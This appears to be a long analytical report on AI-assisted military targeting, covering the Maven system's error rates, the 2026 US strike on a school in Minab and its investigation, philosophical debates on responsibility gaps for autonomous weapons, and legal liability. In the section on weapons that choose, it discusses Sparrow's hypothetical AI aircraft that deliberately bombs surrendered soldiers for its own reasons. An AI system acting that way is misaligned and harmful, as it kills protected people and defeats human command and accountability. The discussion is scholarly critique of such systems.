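The early software was unreliable in some conditions. Manson's book says that the first models detected fewer than 30 percent of objects in unfamiliar terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 percent, but does not say that this happened in Somalia. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, which show that Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Newer versions may be better. These tests measure whether software can recognise an object such as a truck, not whether anyone may lawfully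 attack it.

In October 2019, US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, Syria. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from work. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but someone still had to judge whether the people inside were a threat. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

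A US airstrike in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the US strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. But when Airwars (2026) and *The Independent* investigated, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. If that is true, the military can't examine whether an AI recommendation contributed to al-Rawi's death, even if it is willing to answer for it.

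Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Intercept's article didn't include a response from the Pentagon.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. An Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school was in the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful branch of Iran's military. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers, and others came from local families.

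Death counts differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International counted 156, including 120 children, and Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175.

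That month, The New York Times (2026) reported a military investigation's preliminary finding that officers at US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters in charge of the campaign, had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials involved in the full investigation later told the Los Angeles Times that the strike resulted from an accumulation of smaller decisions.

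The table combines their account with CNN's reporting, as Straight Arrow News relays it, and with Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which describes the usual review process. The Pentagon findings in the table come from unnamed officials, not a published report.

| Step | Person or system | Missed chance | Stated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the site record | Intelligence staff; the main targeting database | The record still listed a Guard facility, although satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by about 2017 | US officials say outdated intelligence was a problem |
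| Reporting the change | An intelligence analyst | The analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database | The Pentagon says the investigation is continuing |
| Acting on warnings | Senior commanders | They approved targets despite alerts that the records were out of date | A White House official says the investigation is continuing |
| Preparing the target list | Centcom staff using Maven | Much of the work that used to take hours took several minutes | Centcom has declined to comment during the investigation |
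| Catching stale data | Some Centcom staff; Maven | Staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence | Palantir says that identifying such deficiencies isn't its responsibility |
| Reviewing civilian harm | Centcom's civilian-harm team, cut from ten people to one | Nobody from the team reviewed the site | Centcom says it is working to improve civilian-harm mitigation |
| Final check, normally 24 to 48 hours before a strike | Human reviewers | Without comparing old and new images, they had little reason to doubt the record | Military experts say it is unclear whether anyone asked for a computer comparison |

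### Old records and ignored warnings

The military could have discovered the school without secret intelligence. A 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school operated openly, and Albergotti notes that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

At least one analyst noticed the changes, so the intelligence agencies didn't simply overlook them. But the note about them never reached the database that people used to build the target list. Even if a commander had asked for everything in that database about the site, the note would not have been there.

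Analysts were also trying to update old records before the war. They started with mobile and more threatening targets and left fixed sites, such as the one in Minab, until later, according to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. This order makes sense if the main worry is that a target, such as a missile launcher, may have moved by the time of the attack. But a building's use can change without any change to its coordinates or its place on a target list.

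Three sources told CNN that the targeting systems contained warnings that some records needed re-checking, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the attack on the school. If they are right, automation bias alone doesn't explain the failure. The participants in Skitka's experiments missed problems that their aid hadn't flagged, whereas these commanders reportedly had a warning and chose not to act on it.

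The warnings may still have been of limited use. CNN reported that much of the intelligence for the opening targets was more than ten years old. Many targets may therefore have carried the same alert, from which the commanders would have known that some records were probably wrong, but not that this building was a school. They could still have re-checked the fixed sites near towns first, or left them off the first day's list.

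The hurry was largely the planners' own choice. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Speed had some value to the planners, who wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. But the school couldn't move, as a missile launcher could, and postponing that strike by a day would have left the rest of the attack almost unchanged.

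### What people expected Maven to do

The Maven Smart System combines more than 150 kinds of data and can suggest targets and the munitions to use against them. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude help by searching and summarising documents. The Minab site was still classified as a Guard facility when staff entered it into Maven along with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

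It is unclear how much of that recommendation came from software. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this doesn't establish that the school was one of them. In Albergotti's account, the site had probably been on a target list that the military had compiled over decades, with lawyers reviewing it. AI was mostly useful for finding unknown or moving targets, not buildings the military had already identified.

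The officials involved in the investigation said that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They didn't know why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake.

Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that people who use such tools often understand them differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir has employees in Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, so the misunderstanding could presumably have been cleared up if anyone had noticed it.

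Palantir's denial may be correct about its contract. But if checking for old data was the government's job, somebody in the government had to do it, and the published accounts don't identify that person. Any staff who thought the software was checking had a reason not to check themselves. This is the problem of many hands, except that part of the process was a program, which could not accept the task or tell anyone that it wasn't doing it.

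According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir gave Maven new functions after the strike that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The person said these functions had already caught some anomalies. The staff's expectation was not absurd, since software can do at least part of this work, but that doesn't mean Palantir had promised to do it in February. It is too early to tell whether the new functions will make people more careful or give them another reason to assume that someone else has checked.

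### Whether to blame the data or the AI

In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that humans, not AI, were to blame for the strike. People had failed to recognise the changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or left it out of the database. Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make such an error because it can take in far more information than a human-led system, and that even an internet search might have prevented the disaster.

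The claim about where the error began fits everything made public since. People made the record and failed to correct it, years before the Pentagon adopted the Maven Smart System across its forces. The claim that AI would have avoided the error is speculation. Centcom had AI, and the error still went uncorrected. Software that compares satellite images might well have detected the new walls, but someone would have had to apply it to this site.

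The later accounts from the investigation don't really contradict the former officials, because the error could have come from data kept by people, and misplaced trust in AI could still be one reason nobody caught it. The software may also have contributed by making it possible to prepare so many targets so quickly. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told Albergotti that militaries risk relying too heavily on machine outputs and "short-circuiting critical human review".

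Both sets of sources may have had reasons to favour one explanation. Former officials who worked with these tools might want to protect their reputations, and current officials who opposed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's staff cuts might want to emphasise the cuts. Readers cannot assess these motives without knowing who the sources are.

### The missing civilian-harm review

The Biden administration had expanded the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams after a drone strike in Kabul mistakenly killed ten civilians in August 2021. The teams' reviews could include mapping a target's civilian surroundings, estimating how many civilians were present and proposing less risky ways to attack.

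Hegseth cut these teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, according to people who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. Straight Arrow News reports that Centcom later refilled a few positions to help with the war in Iran.

The staff shortage only partly explains why nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials said there was also a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. The reviews had become routine but weren't compulsory, so commanders could skip them without breaking a rule.

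A review might not have saved the school, because the one remaining specialist might have relied on the same database, with the same faulty record. But mapping a target's surroundings involves looking for schools, which gives a reviewer a reason to consult other sources. A team of ten would still have struggled to do this for more than 1,000 targets in a few days, unless it concentrated on old records and sites near civilians.

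### The UN's findings and the American response

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a group of experts who report to the UN Human Rights Council, published its conclusions on 17 September 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had attacked the school, that the attack was indiscriminate and that it amounted to a war crime. The mission described the school as a clearly identifiable civilian building and found no evidence of military use.

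According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the UN mission thought the failure to update the intelligence and verify the target went beyond negligence. It said the United States attacked while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and was reckless about that risk.

If CNN's sources are right, its reporting would support part of that conclusion, because commanders who override a warning know they are taking a risk. It is less clear that they knew of a substantial risk at this site. Whether such knowledge is enough to convict an individual is a separate legal question.

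The mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This does not appear in the leaked accounts of the Pentagon investigation. If the mission is right, an outdated database entry was not the only reason for the strike, and someone should also have verified the report about the commander.

The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports centre in Lamerd, which it said killed or injured 22 civilians. Centcom had said in March that US forces didn't attack Lamerd that day.

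The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report, and the US mission in Geneva didn't immediately respond to Reuters. US officials have repeatedly said that the United States doesn't target civilians. That denial doesn't address the UN mission's accusation, which was that the United States acted recklessly, not that it bombed the school on purpose.

President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible for the strike on the school. In June he said that nobody had attacked it on purpose and, as Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* reports, that "mistakes are made" in war. In July he told Fox News that he doubted anyone could ever say what had happened. But officials involved in the investigation said that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had struck the school, and one of CNN's sources said that officials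 knew within days how the mistake had happened.

Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, pressed Admiral Cooper about this in May. Smith said the military used to acknowledge such mistakes quickly, even when it needed longer to work out how to prevent them. Cooper has promised Congress transparency, but the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

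### The unpublished Pentagon report

The published accounts of Minab all describe outdated intelligence and a change to the site that didn't reach the targeting database. But many of them relay the same reporting by CNN or Bloomberg, so there is less independent confirmation than the number of articles suggests. Anyone can check the satellite images, which makes them stronger evidence. The claims about Maven are weaker because they depend on unnamed officials' statements about what other unnamed people expected.

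Officials said the full investigation began in March and by autumn had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to delay the report's release until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report since the elections on 3 November.

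A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could postpone that deadline by continuing to say the investigation isn't finished.

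## Whether anyone is morally responsible for a machine's error

Published accounts of the Minab strike mention several people who could have acted differently, such as the commanders who reportedly overrode warnings. Philosophers who write about responsibility gaps worry more about cases where everyone seems to have done their job but a machine still kills the wrong people.

Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Its target profile describes a truck-mounted missile launcher, and it can strike without human approval. It attacks a bus carrying long irrigation pipes on its roof and kills 12 passengers. The manufacturer had tested the munition carefully, and the commander had followed the manual. The families want to know who is to blame.

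### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. A driver whose brakes suddenly fail lacks control. A nurse who injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle controls the syringe but doesn't know what is in it.

Both excuses can fail. The driver may have skipped years of maintenance, and the nurse may have noticed that the liquid was an odd colour. Without the words "should have known", people could avoid blame by not finding things out.

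### Machines that learn

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that some machines leave nobody who meets these conditions. Normally, a machine's manual helps to settle who is responsible. It tells the operator what the machine will do, and so gives the operator control. If someone burns down their house with an ordinary candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Machines that learn upset this arrangement:

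1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can sufficiently predict and control it.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it follows, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can sufficiently predict or control it.
3. Nobody else has enough control over it either.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm such machines cause.

One of his examples is a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and strands an executive on the 34th floor, causing the executive to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's performance will improve in the long run, but not what it will do on a given morning. The mistake is not necessarily a defect, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

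Matthias doesn't think a known error rate solves the problem, because even if 97 percent of lifts work almost perfectly, any particular lift might not. But blame doesn't seem to require knowing how a particular case will turn out. A drunk driver can't predict which journey will end in a crash, but knows enough about the risk to deserve blame when one does. Likewise, a commander who knows that one attack in 20 hits a civilian vehicle may know enough to decide against a launch.

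His argument also covers fewer weapons than it might appear to. An armed force can stop a weapon from learning once it is in the air, and the philosopher Seumas Miller thinks this may keep its unpredictability low (Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*). The weapon could still surprise people, because nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by inspecting it. Engineers can only test it, and they may never have tested it on a bus with pipes on the roof.

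### Weapons that choose

Matthias thought society couldn't do without learning machines and would have to find new ways to assign responsibility. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, concluded that armies shouldn't use highly autonomous weapons at all. He imagined an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. It isn't malfunctioning and it has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs roughly as follows:

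1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war unless someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't fairly bear it, because they could neither predict nor control what the weapon would choose.
3. The commander can't fairly bear it, because orders influence such a weapon without determining what it attacks.
4. The weapon can't bear it, because nobody can punish a machine.
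5. There is no other candidate.
6. Therefore, it is wrong to use such a weapon in war.

Sparrow bases the opening premise on respect for the people killed. He thinks that if nobody is responsible for killing enemies, we treat them like vermin. He adds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and that nobody could prosecute war crimes without identifying a culprit. He accepts that any war involves accidents for which no one is responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

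Campaigners and scholars often apply this argument to weapons much simpler than the one Sparrow imagined. He compared the autonomous weapons of 2007 to long-range artillery, where the commander is responsible for shells that land off target. The munition that hit the bus seems closer to a stray shell than to an aircraft that acts for its own reasons. But Sparrow expected armies to move towards more autonomous weapons, because battles are getting faster and an enemy can jam the link to a human operator.

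### Blaming the machine or its makers

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* uses the phrase "no appropriate subject of punishment" for the objection that nobody would be left to punish. Sparrow considers fining a robot, locking it up or destroying it, but he thinks none of these would count as punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that people took seriously. If we learned that another robot had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had wronged the one we punished. A robot that met this test would be a moral person, so sending it to die in place of a soldier would save no lives overall.

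The philosopher Daniel Tigard has suggested that people can sanction a machine by restricting its tasks or rewriting its code. These changes might prevent a similar error, but they don't punish the machine, any more than replacing faulty brakes punishes a car.

The case for excusing the programmers is weaker. Sparrow says that manufacturers who disclose that a weapon may attack the wrong targets pass responsibility to whoever uses it, but that depends on what they disclose. A commander learns almost nothing from "may misidentify vehicles", while "attacked 3 of 60 buses in tests" would be a serious warning. Sparrow also compares blaming programmers for an autonomous weapon to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do, but weapon makers, unlike parents, design what they make for a purpose and sell it to an army.

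The munition's programmers may still have a good excuse. If they tested it on every kind of vehicle a careful engineer would have thought of, they helped cause the deaths but were not culpable for them.

### What a commander controls

In 2019 the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich challenged the claim that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. A commander can usually keep the weapon on the ground, send it somewhere without roads or limit how long it flies. We blame someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground when it bites a child, even though they didn't choose which child it would bite.

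Sparrow's best answer is to compare autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children can make decisions that their commanders don't control, yet they don't understand enough to be fully responsible for killing. He thinks autonomous weapons could likewise be independent enough to excuse the people who sent them but not advanced enough to be blamed themselves.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use this comparison to argue against him. They accept that a gap can exist when a child commits a terrible act that the parents couldn't have foreseen. But Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and armed them, is plainly responsible for the killings the children carried out. It is negligent to give anyone a dangerous tool they aren't competent to use, just as it is negligent to let a learner driver drive alone.

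This reply shows that a half-competent agent does not automatically excuse whoever sent it. It is weaker support for blaming a commander for the attack on the bus. Kony knew his fighters would kill unjustly and wanted them to, but a commander with good evidence that a munition recognises launchers better than pilots do has not been negligent in trusting it, even if it eventually makes a mistake.

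Military writers often reply that the command structure determines who is responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility for an autonomous weapon. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, gives the example of a navy that relieves a ship's captain of command after her crew negligently causes a collision while she is asleep. Filler concludes that a commander who delegates the execution of an attack remains responsible for it.

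The captain's case shows that she must answer for her ship and can lose her post over it, but not that she deserves moral blame for any deaths. Blame would depend on whether, for example, she had trained her crew badly or left an exhausted officer in charge.

### Knowing that a weapon is unpredictable

Miller denies that unpredictable weapons create a moral responsibility gap, although he leaves room for a legal one. If politicians and commanders knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable and deployed it anyway, they are responsible for the unjust harm that follows. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller calls this joint responsibility, meaning that each person is responsible for what they did together.

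In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for deliberately using an unpredictable system that unlawfully kills civilians, even if nobody can explain why the system did it. The commander didn't need to foresee the specific strike to know that the system shouldn't be launched.

This makes unpredictability a reason to blame the commander, whereas Matthias treated it as an excuse. The reply is convincing when the risk is serious and the commander has no good reason to take it, but less so when the risk is small and the reason is strong. All weapons are somewhat unpredictable, so a commander who knows only that a munition will occasionally make mistakes is in the same position as one who orders an artillery barrage.

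Miller accepts that such risks can be worth taking. He thinks a country fighting for its existence, as Ukraine arguably is, might be justified in using an autonomous weapon with a small warhead against enemy soldiers. If so, a commander could be responsible for a death, in the sense of having knowingly risked it, without deserving blame.

### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller accept that nobody would be to blame for some deaths, but argue that this needn't make a weapon wrong to use. They compare the weapon to a bridge. Engineers must build the bridge to cope with the traffic and weather it is likely to meet, officials must set and enforce the standard, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If the bridge collapses under ordinary conditions, at least one of these people is responsible. But if a flood expected only once in 300 years destroys it, perhaps nobody is, because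 building it to survive would have taken money from better uses.

They use the term "tolerance level" for the reliability that a system ought to achieve. For a weapon, this would include how reliably it must attack only combatants. If the level allowed one wrongful attack in 100, and the weapon met it, nobody would be blameworthy for the occasional civilian death.

The obvious objection is that bridge users accept a small risk in return for a benefit, while the bus passengers did not agree to any risk. Simpson and Müller reply with imaginary policies, partly borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman, for reducing a risk of death to 20 million people.

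| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Help everyone equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Help most people but endanger some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| Help everyone, but some more than others | No risk for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

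Endangering some people to help the rest leads to fewer deaths than helping everyone equally, but it seems unfair because it makes one million people five times more likely to die than if the government does nothing. The last policy seems acceptable because nobody ends up worse off. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble it, because the army that uses them removes the risk to its own soldiers, and civilians on the other side also become safer if the weapons kill fewer of them than human soldiers would.

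They therefore require that the weapons pose less risk to civilians than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as is technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the second condition could leave engineers to decide how much risk is acceptable. They point out that courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define negligent medicine, since a profession's standards may serve its own interests. They also say that nobody has yet worked out what reasonable care means for AI, so appealing to reasonable care assumes an answer to the question at issue.

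The comparison with human soldiers is also hard to make in a real war. An army would need to know how many civilians its soldiers would have killed if it hadn't used the weapons. That depends on what the commander would have done instead, and the commander might have done nothing.

### Answering for harm without being to blame

A person can sometimes answer for a harm that wasn't their fault. In 2022 the philosopher Maximilian Kiener argued that, before or after an AI causes harm, people can make themselves answerable for it simply by saying so, much as they can give consent. He rejected an earlier proposal that commanders should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons do.

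The distinction is sensible, because a promise to accept blame doesn't make a blameless officer guilty. But an officer who takes on answerability can meet the families, explain the decision to launch and help prevent another attack. This would give the families part of what Sparrow thinks they deserve.

Kiener's proposal has two weaknesses. The officer may be unable to say why the munition picked out the bus, and can then explain only why they trusted the munition. Taking responsibility could also become a ritual in which an army names someone to express regret and changes nothing. The proposal is more useful if the person who takes responsibility has the authority to ground the weapon.

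Tigard argues that technology creates no special responsibility gap. Responsibility includes several practices, such as asking for reasons, judging character and demanding that people do better, and people can continue these even when a machine's behaviour is hard to predict. He is right that the failure of one kind of responsibility doesn't remove the others. But someone who fears a gap in culpability can accept this and still say that nobody deserves blame for the 12 deaths.

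### Four gaps and the wish to punish

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci avoid some of this confusion by separating four gaps, each of which can occur without a learning machine:

- *Culpability gap.* A harm seems to call for blame, but everyone has a legitimate excuse. For example, nobody involved in an automated car's crash could individually have predicted or prevented it.
- *Moral accountability gap.* People can't explain their own decisions to one another. A doctor may be unable to tell a patient why a program produced a diagnosis.
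- *Public accountability gap.* Citizens can't get an explanation from the state. Private contractors have been unable or unwilling to explain mistakes in software that US states used to allocate welfare benefits.
- *Active responsibility gap.* People don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or can't or won't fulfil it. A soldier may know the law perfectly well but lack the training to use a new weapon lawfully, or give in to pressure from superiors.

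Matthias and Sparrow write mainly about culpability. Both accountability gaps concern what this report calls answerability. The active responsibility gap concerns duties that apply before any harm occurs, so closing it could prevent some of the other gaps.

In 2016, the legal philosopher John Danaher described another problem, the retribution gap. When something terrible happens, people tend to want someone to punish. If a robot caused the harm, that wish remains, but there may be no suitable person to punish. A culpability gap depends on whether anyone deserves blame, while a retribution gap also depends on how people feel. If the public regarded the bus attack as a pure accident, there might be a culpability gap but no retribution gap.

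Danaher warned that people may look for a scapegoat to satisfy the wish for retribution. A retribution gap may therefore go unnoticed in practice, because somebody is still punished. The concept of the moral crumple zone describes who that person is likely to be.

### When a person approves every strike

Requiring human approval is the most common proposal for avoiding responsibility gaps, but most of them can still occur.

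| Gap | Can it arise when a human approves every strike? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Yes, if everyone, including the person approving, had good grounds to trust the output | A crew with one minute to decide and little evidence against its software |
| Moral accountability | Yes | An officer can explain why they approved a target but not why the software ranked it first |
| Public accountability | Yes | The US military said it couldn't tell whether it had used AI in specific strikes |
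| Active responsibility | Yes | Centcom staff reportedly expected Maven to catch old intelligence |
| Retribution | Less often, because there is an obvious person to punish | The public blames an analyst for approving a target in three minutes |

Sparrow raised the problem in 2007. He described software that uses icons to show a fighter pilot whether other aircraft are friendly or hostile, and asked whether the pilot is responsible for acting on an incorrect icon. The pilot decides to fire, but mostly for reasons that come from the software.

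Approval narrows the culpability gap only if the person approving has a fair chance to discover the mistake. Matthias noticed a related difficulty with medical software for places that have no specialist. A specialist could check every diagnosis and accept responsibility for it, but then the software would be unnecessary. An army that buys software because it has too few analysts to examine every target faces much the same difficulty.

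### Gaps that institutions create

Filler argues that any accountability gap that comes with AI results from a deliberate or negligent institutional choice, not from the technology itself. He worries that leaders will use AI as a "moral car wash", letting scores and procedures make them feel that a machine authorised the violence. He also argues that AI can make a decision easier to trace, because a computer can log what it evaluated and rejected. The log gives an inquiry evidence, though it doesn't by itself make anyone accountable.

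Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, reaches a similar conclusion about civilian drone swarms in disaster response. Many problems arise where screen design, organisational routines and official policy meet. For example, a policy of human oversight may become a prompt on a dashboard. The operator who clicks it remains formally responsible but may have no practical way to object. Longo reviewed other people's research and did not test how often this happens.

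The reports about Minab fit this explanation well. People decided to keep an analyst's note in a separate system, shrink the civilian-harm team and attack more than 1,000 targets in a day, and none of those decisions followed from how a neural network works.

Still, the technology affects which choices an institution has. An army can order a commander to explain every strike, but the commander can't fully obey if nobody can explain why the program selected a target. Filler would reply that nobody should use a weapon they can't reliably understand in the conditions where they mean to use it. That rule is reasonable, and anyone who ignored it would be culpable. But he also warns that refusing to use AI can lead to more civilian deaths if the older method is less accurate, so his argument doesn't always favour the weapon that is easiest to understand.

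Blaming an institutional choice also raises the question of who made it. If a staff of hundreds produced a bad policy over ten years, the problem of many hands returns. Tracing responsibility among them may still be easier than explaining an error inside a neural network, since people can testify and leave documents.

### The bus, with different facts

Answers about the bus differ between positions and depend on what people knew. The writers below didn't discuss this case, so the answers in the table are inferences from their general arguments.

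| Position | Careful tests found no errors | Errors were frequent and the commander knew |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody, if the munition learns in use | Probably still nobody, since an error rate doesn't predict a particular attack |
| Sparrow | The commander, as with a stray shell | The commander, unless the weapon truly chooses its own targets |
| Himmelreich | The commander had control, but may lack the knowledge needed for blame | The commander |
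| Miller | Nobody, unless someone should have known of the danger | The commander, jointly with others who knew |
| Simpson and Müller | Nobody is to blame if the munition met a fair standard | Whoever approved or used a munition that failed the standard |
| Kiener | An officer can choose to answer for the deaths | The commander must answer anyway |
| Tigard | People can still demand reasons and improvements | The commander |
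| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | Possibly nobody is culpable, but others must still explain | The commander is culpable and must explain |
| Filler | The commander must answer for the launch | The commander, for disregarding a foreseeable harm |

Almost everyone blames a commander who knew that a weapon often made errors. Suppose an autonomous munition had hit civilian vehicles in 3 of its last 60 attacks, and a commander, knowing this, sent it over a busy road when waiting for a night-time curfew would have worked just as well. The commander couldn't predict which vehicle it would hit, but this seems a poor excuse.

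If the commander had received a report of those errors but not read it, the commander should have known about them and is still to blame, though perhaps less so. If headquarters had filed the report where commanders couldn't see it, the commander may have a full excuse. Blame may then fall on whoever knew about the errors and left the munition in service.

Someone may be responsible for a wrongful attack even if tests found no errors. A munition that attacks one in 500 civilian vehicles would still have about a 14 percent chance of ignoring 1,000 in a row during testing. If it were then used in an area that 500 civilian vehicles pass through, it would make one wrongful attack on average. A commander who doesn't know this may be blameless, but the officials who approved the munition should have understood that 1,000 successful tests couldn't rule out this error rate.

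Now suppose that everyone knows the error rate and it is low. The munition hits a civilian vehicle in 1 percent of attacks, compared with 3 percent for pilots. This is not enough to meet Simpson and Müller's first condition, which concerns the total risk to civilians, not the risk in each attack. Suppose pilots would have made 100 attacks and hit three civilian vehicles on average, but the munitions are cheap enough for the commander to order 500 attacks, which will hit five on average. Unless the pilots would eventually have had to make many of the 400 extra attacks anyway, the more accurate weapon has made civilians less safe, and the commander needs to justify the extra attacks.

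## Who can be held liable in law

To hold anyone liable for the school strike, a court would need jurisdiction over the defendant and a rule that the defendant broke. Suppose the strike happens in a war between two states. As before, the analyst has three minutes, relies on an old database entry and doesn't open a recent photograph, and everyone later in the chain trusts the file. The families of the dead children could try to hold the state, the individuals or the software company liable. They might well fail against all of them, even though several people were careless.

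### What the person approving a target must check

An attacker's duty to check a target comes mainly from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran haven't joined it. But according to the ICRC's online casebook, rules on conducting hostilities also exist in customary law, which covers states outside the treaty and develops from what states do and accept as law.

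Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and take constant care to spare civilians. Many governments understand "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

Opening the photograph was clearly feasible, because the building couldn't move and studying the picture properly would have taken five minutes. A crew that believes a missile is heading towards it may not have time for a similar check. The three-minute limit is harder to classify. If it counts as just another circumstance, a commander could reduce the duty by ordering everyone to work faster. It makes more sense to treat the limit as the commander's own decision, which needs a military justification.

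Under Article 52, attackers who aren't sure whether the enemy is using a school for military purposes must presume that it isn't. The Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law-of-war manual in 2023. The presumption protects a school only if someone has a reason to doubt the file. In the example, the best reason was the entry's age, which the integrator had left off the screen.

Richard Moyes, an arms-control campaigner, argued at an expert meeting recorded in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that software can't perform legal duties for the people who use it. A machine may follow a process that resembles a legal rule, but the rules are addressed to people, who must make a legal judgment about each attack. He worried that armed forces would stretch the meaning of "an attack" until one judgment covered too wide an area or too long a period for anyone to know enough about the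 individual targets. Approving 200 ranked targets with one click would raise the same worry. Moyes accepted that existing law doesn't set an exact limit.

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar considers what the duty means for someone approving a software recommendation. For example, a civilian who joins in the fighting loses legal protection only while doing so. A score based on phone records can't show what the person is doing now, so someone who sees only the score can't make the legal assessment. Villar thinks software that only displays information is compatible with human judgment, but software that generates ready-made targets makes due care unfeasible.

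That conclusion seems too broad, because the analyst in the example could have looked at the photograph. But Villar is right that approving a recommendation isn't the same as verifying it. To verify the target, the analyst would have to identify the building from a source the software didn't use, check how recent that source is, and reject the target or ask for help if doubt remained.

### Compensation from the state

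Failing to take a feasible precaution isn't a war crime in itself, but it puts the state in breach of international law. Paola Gaeta, a law professor who spoke at the same ICRC meeting, regarded this as the great advantage of state responsibility over criminal law. A claimant must show that an act broke international law and that it was the state's act, but doesn't have to prove what any individual intended or knew.

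A strike by a state's armed forces is easy to attribute to the state. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) explain that the conduct of a state's own organs counts as the state's conduct, so it doesn't matter who or what carried out the action. They are writing about cyber weapons, but the rule is general. A claimant would find it much harder to attribute a strike to a state that had only lent its software to an allied militia. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice required effective control of the particular operation. It decided that financing and equipping a rebel force, and even selecting its targets, didn't amount to such control.

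A state can't avoid liability by blaming the machine for an ordinary malfunction. Gaeta said that the state would have to prove that the event was completely unexpected and that it could have taken no reasonable precautions against it.

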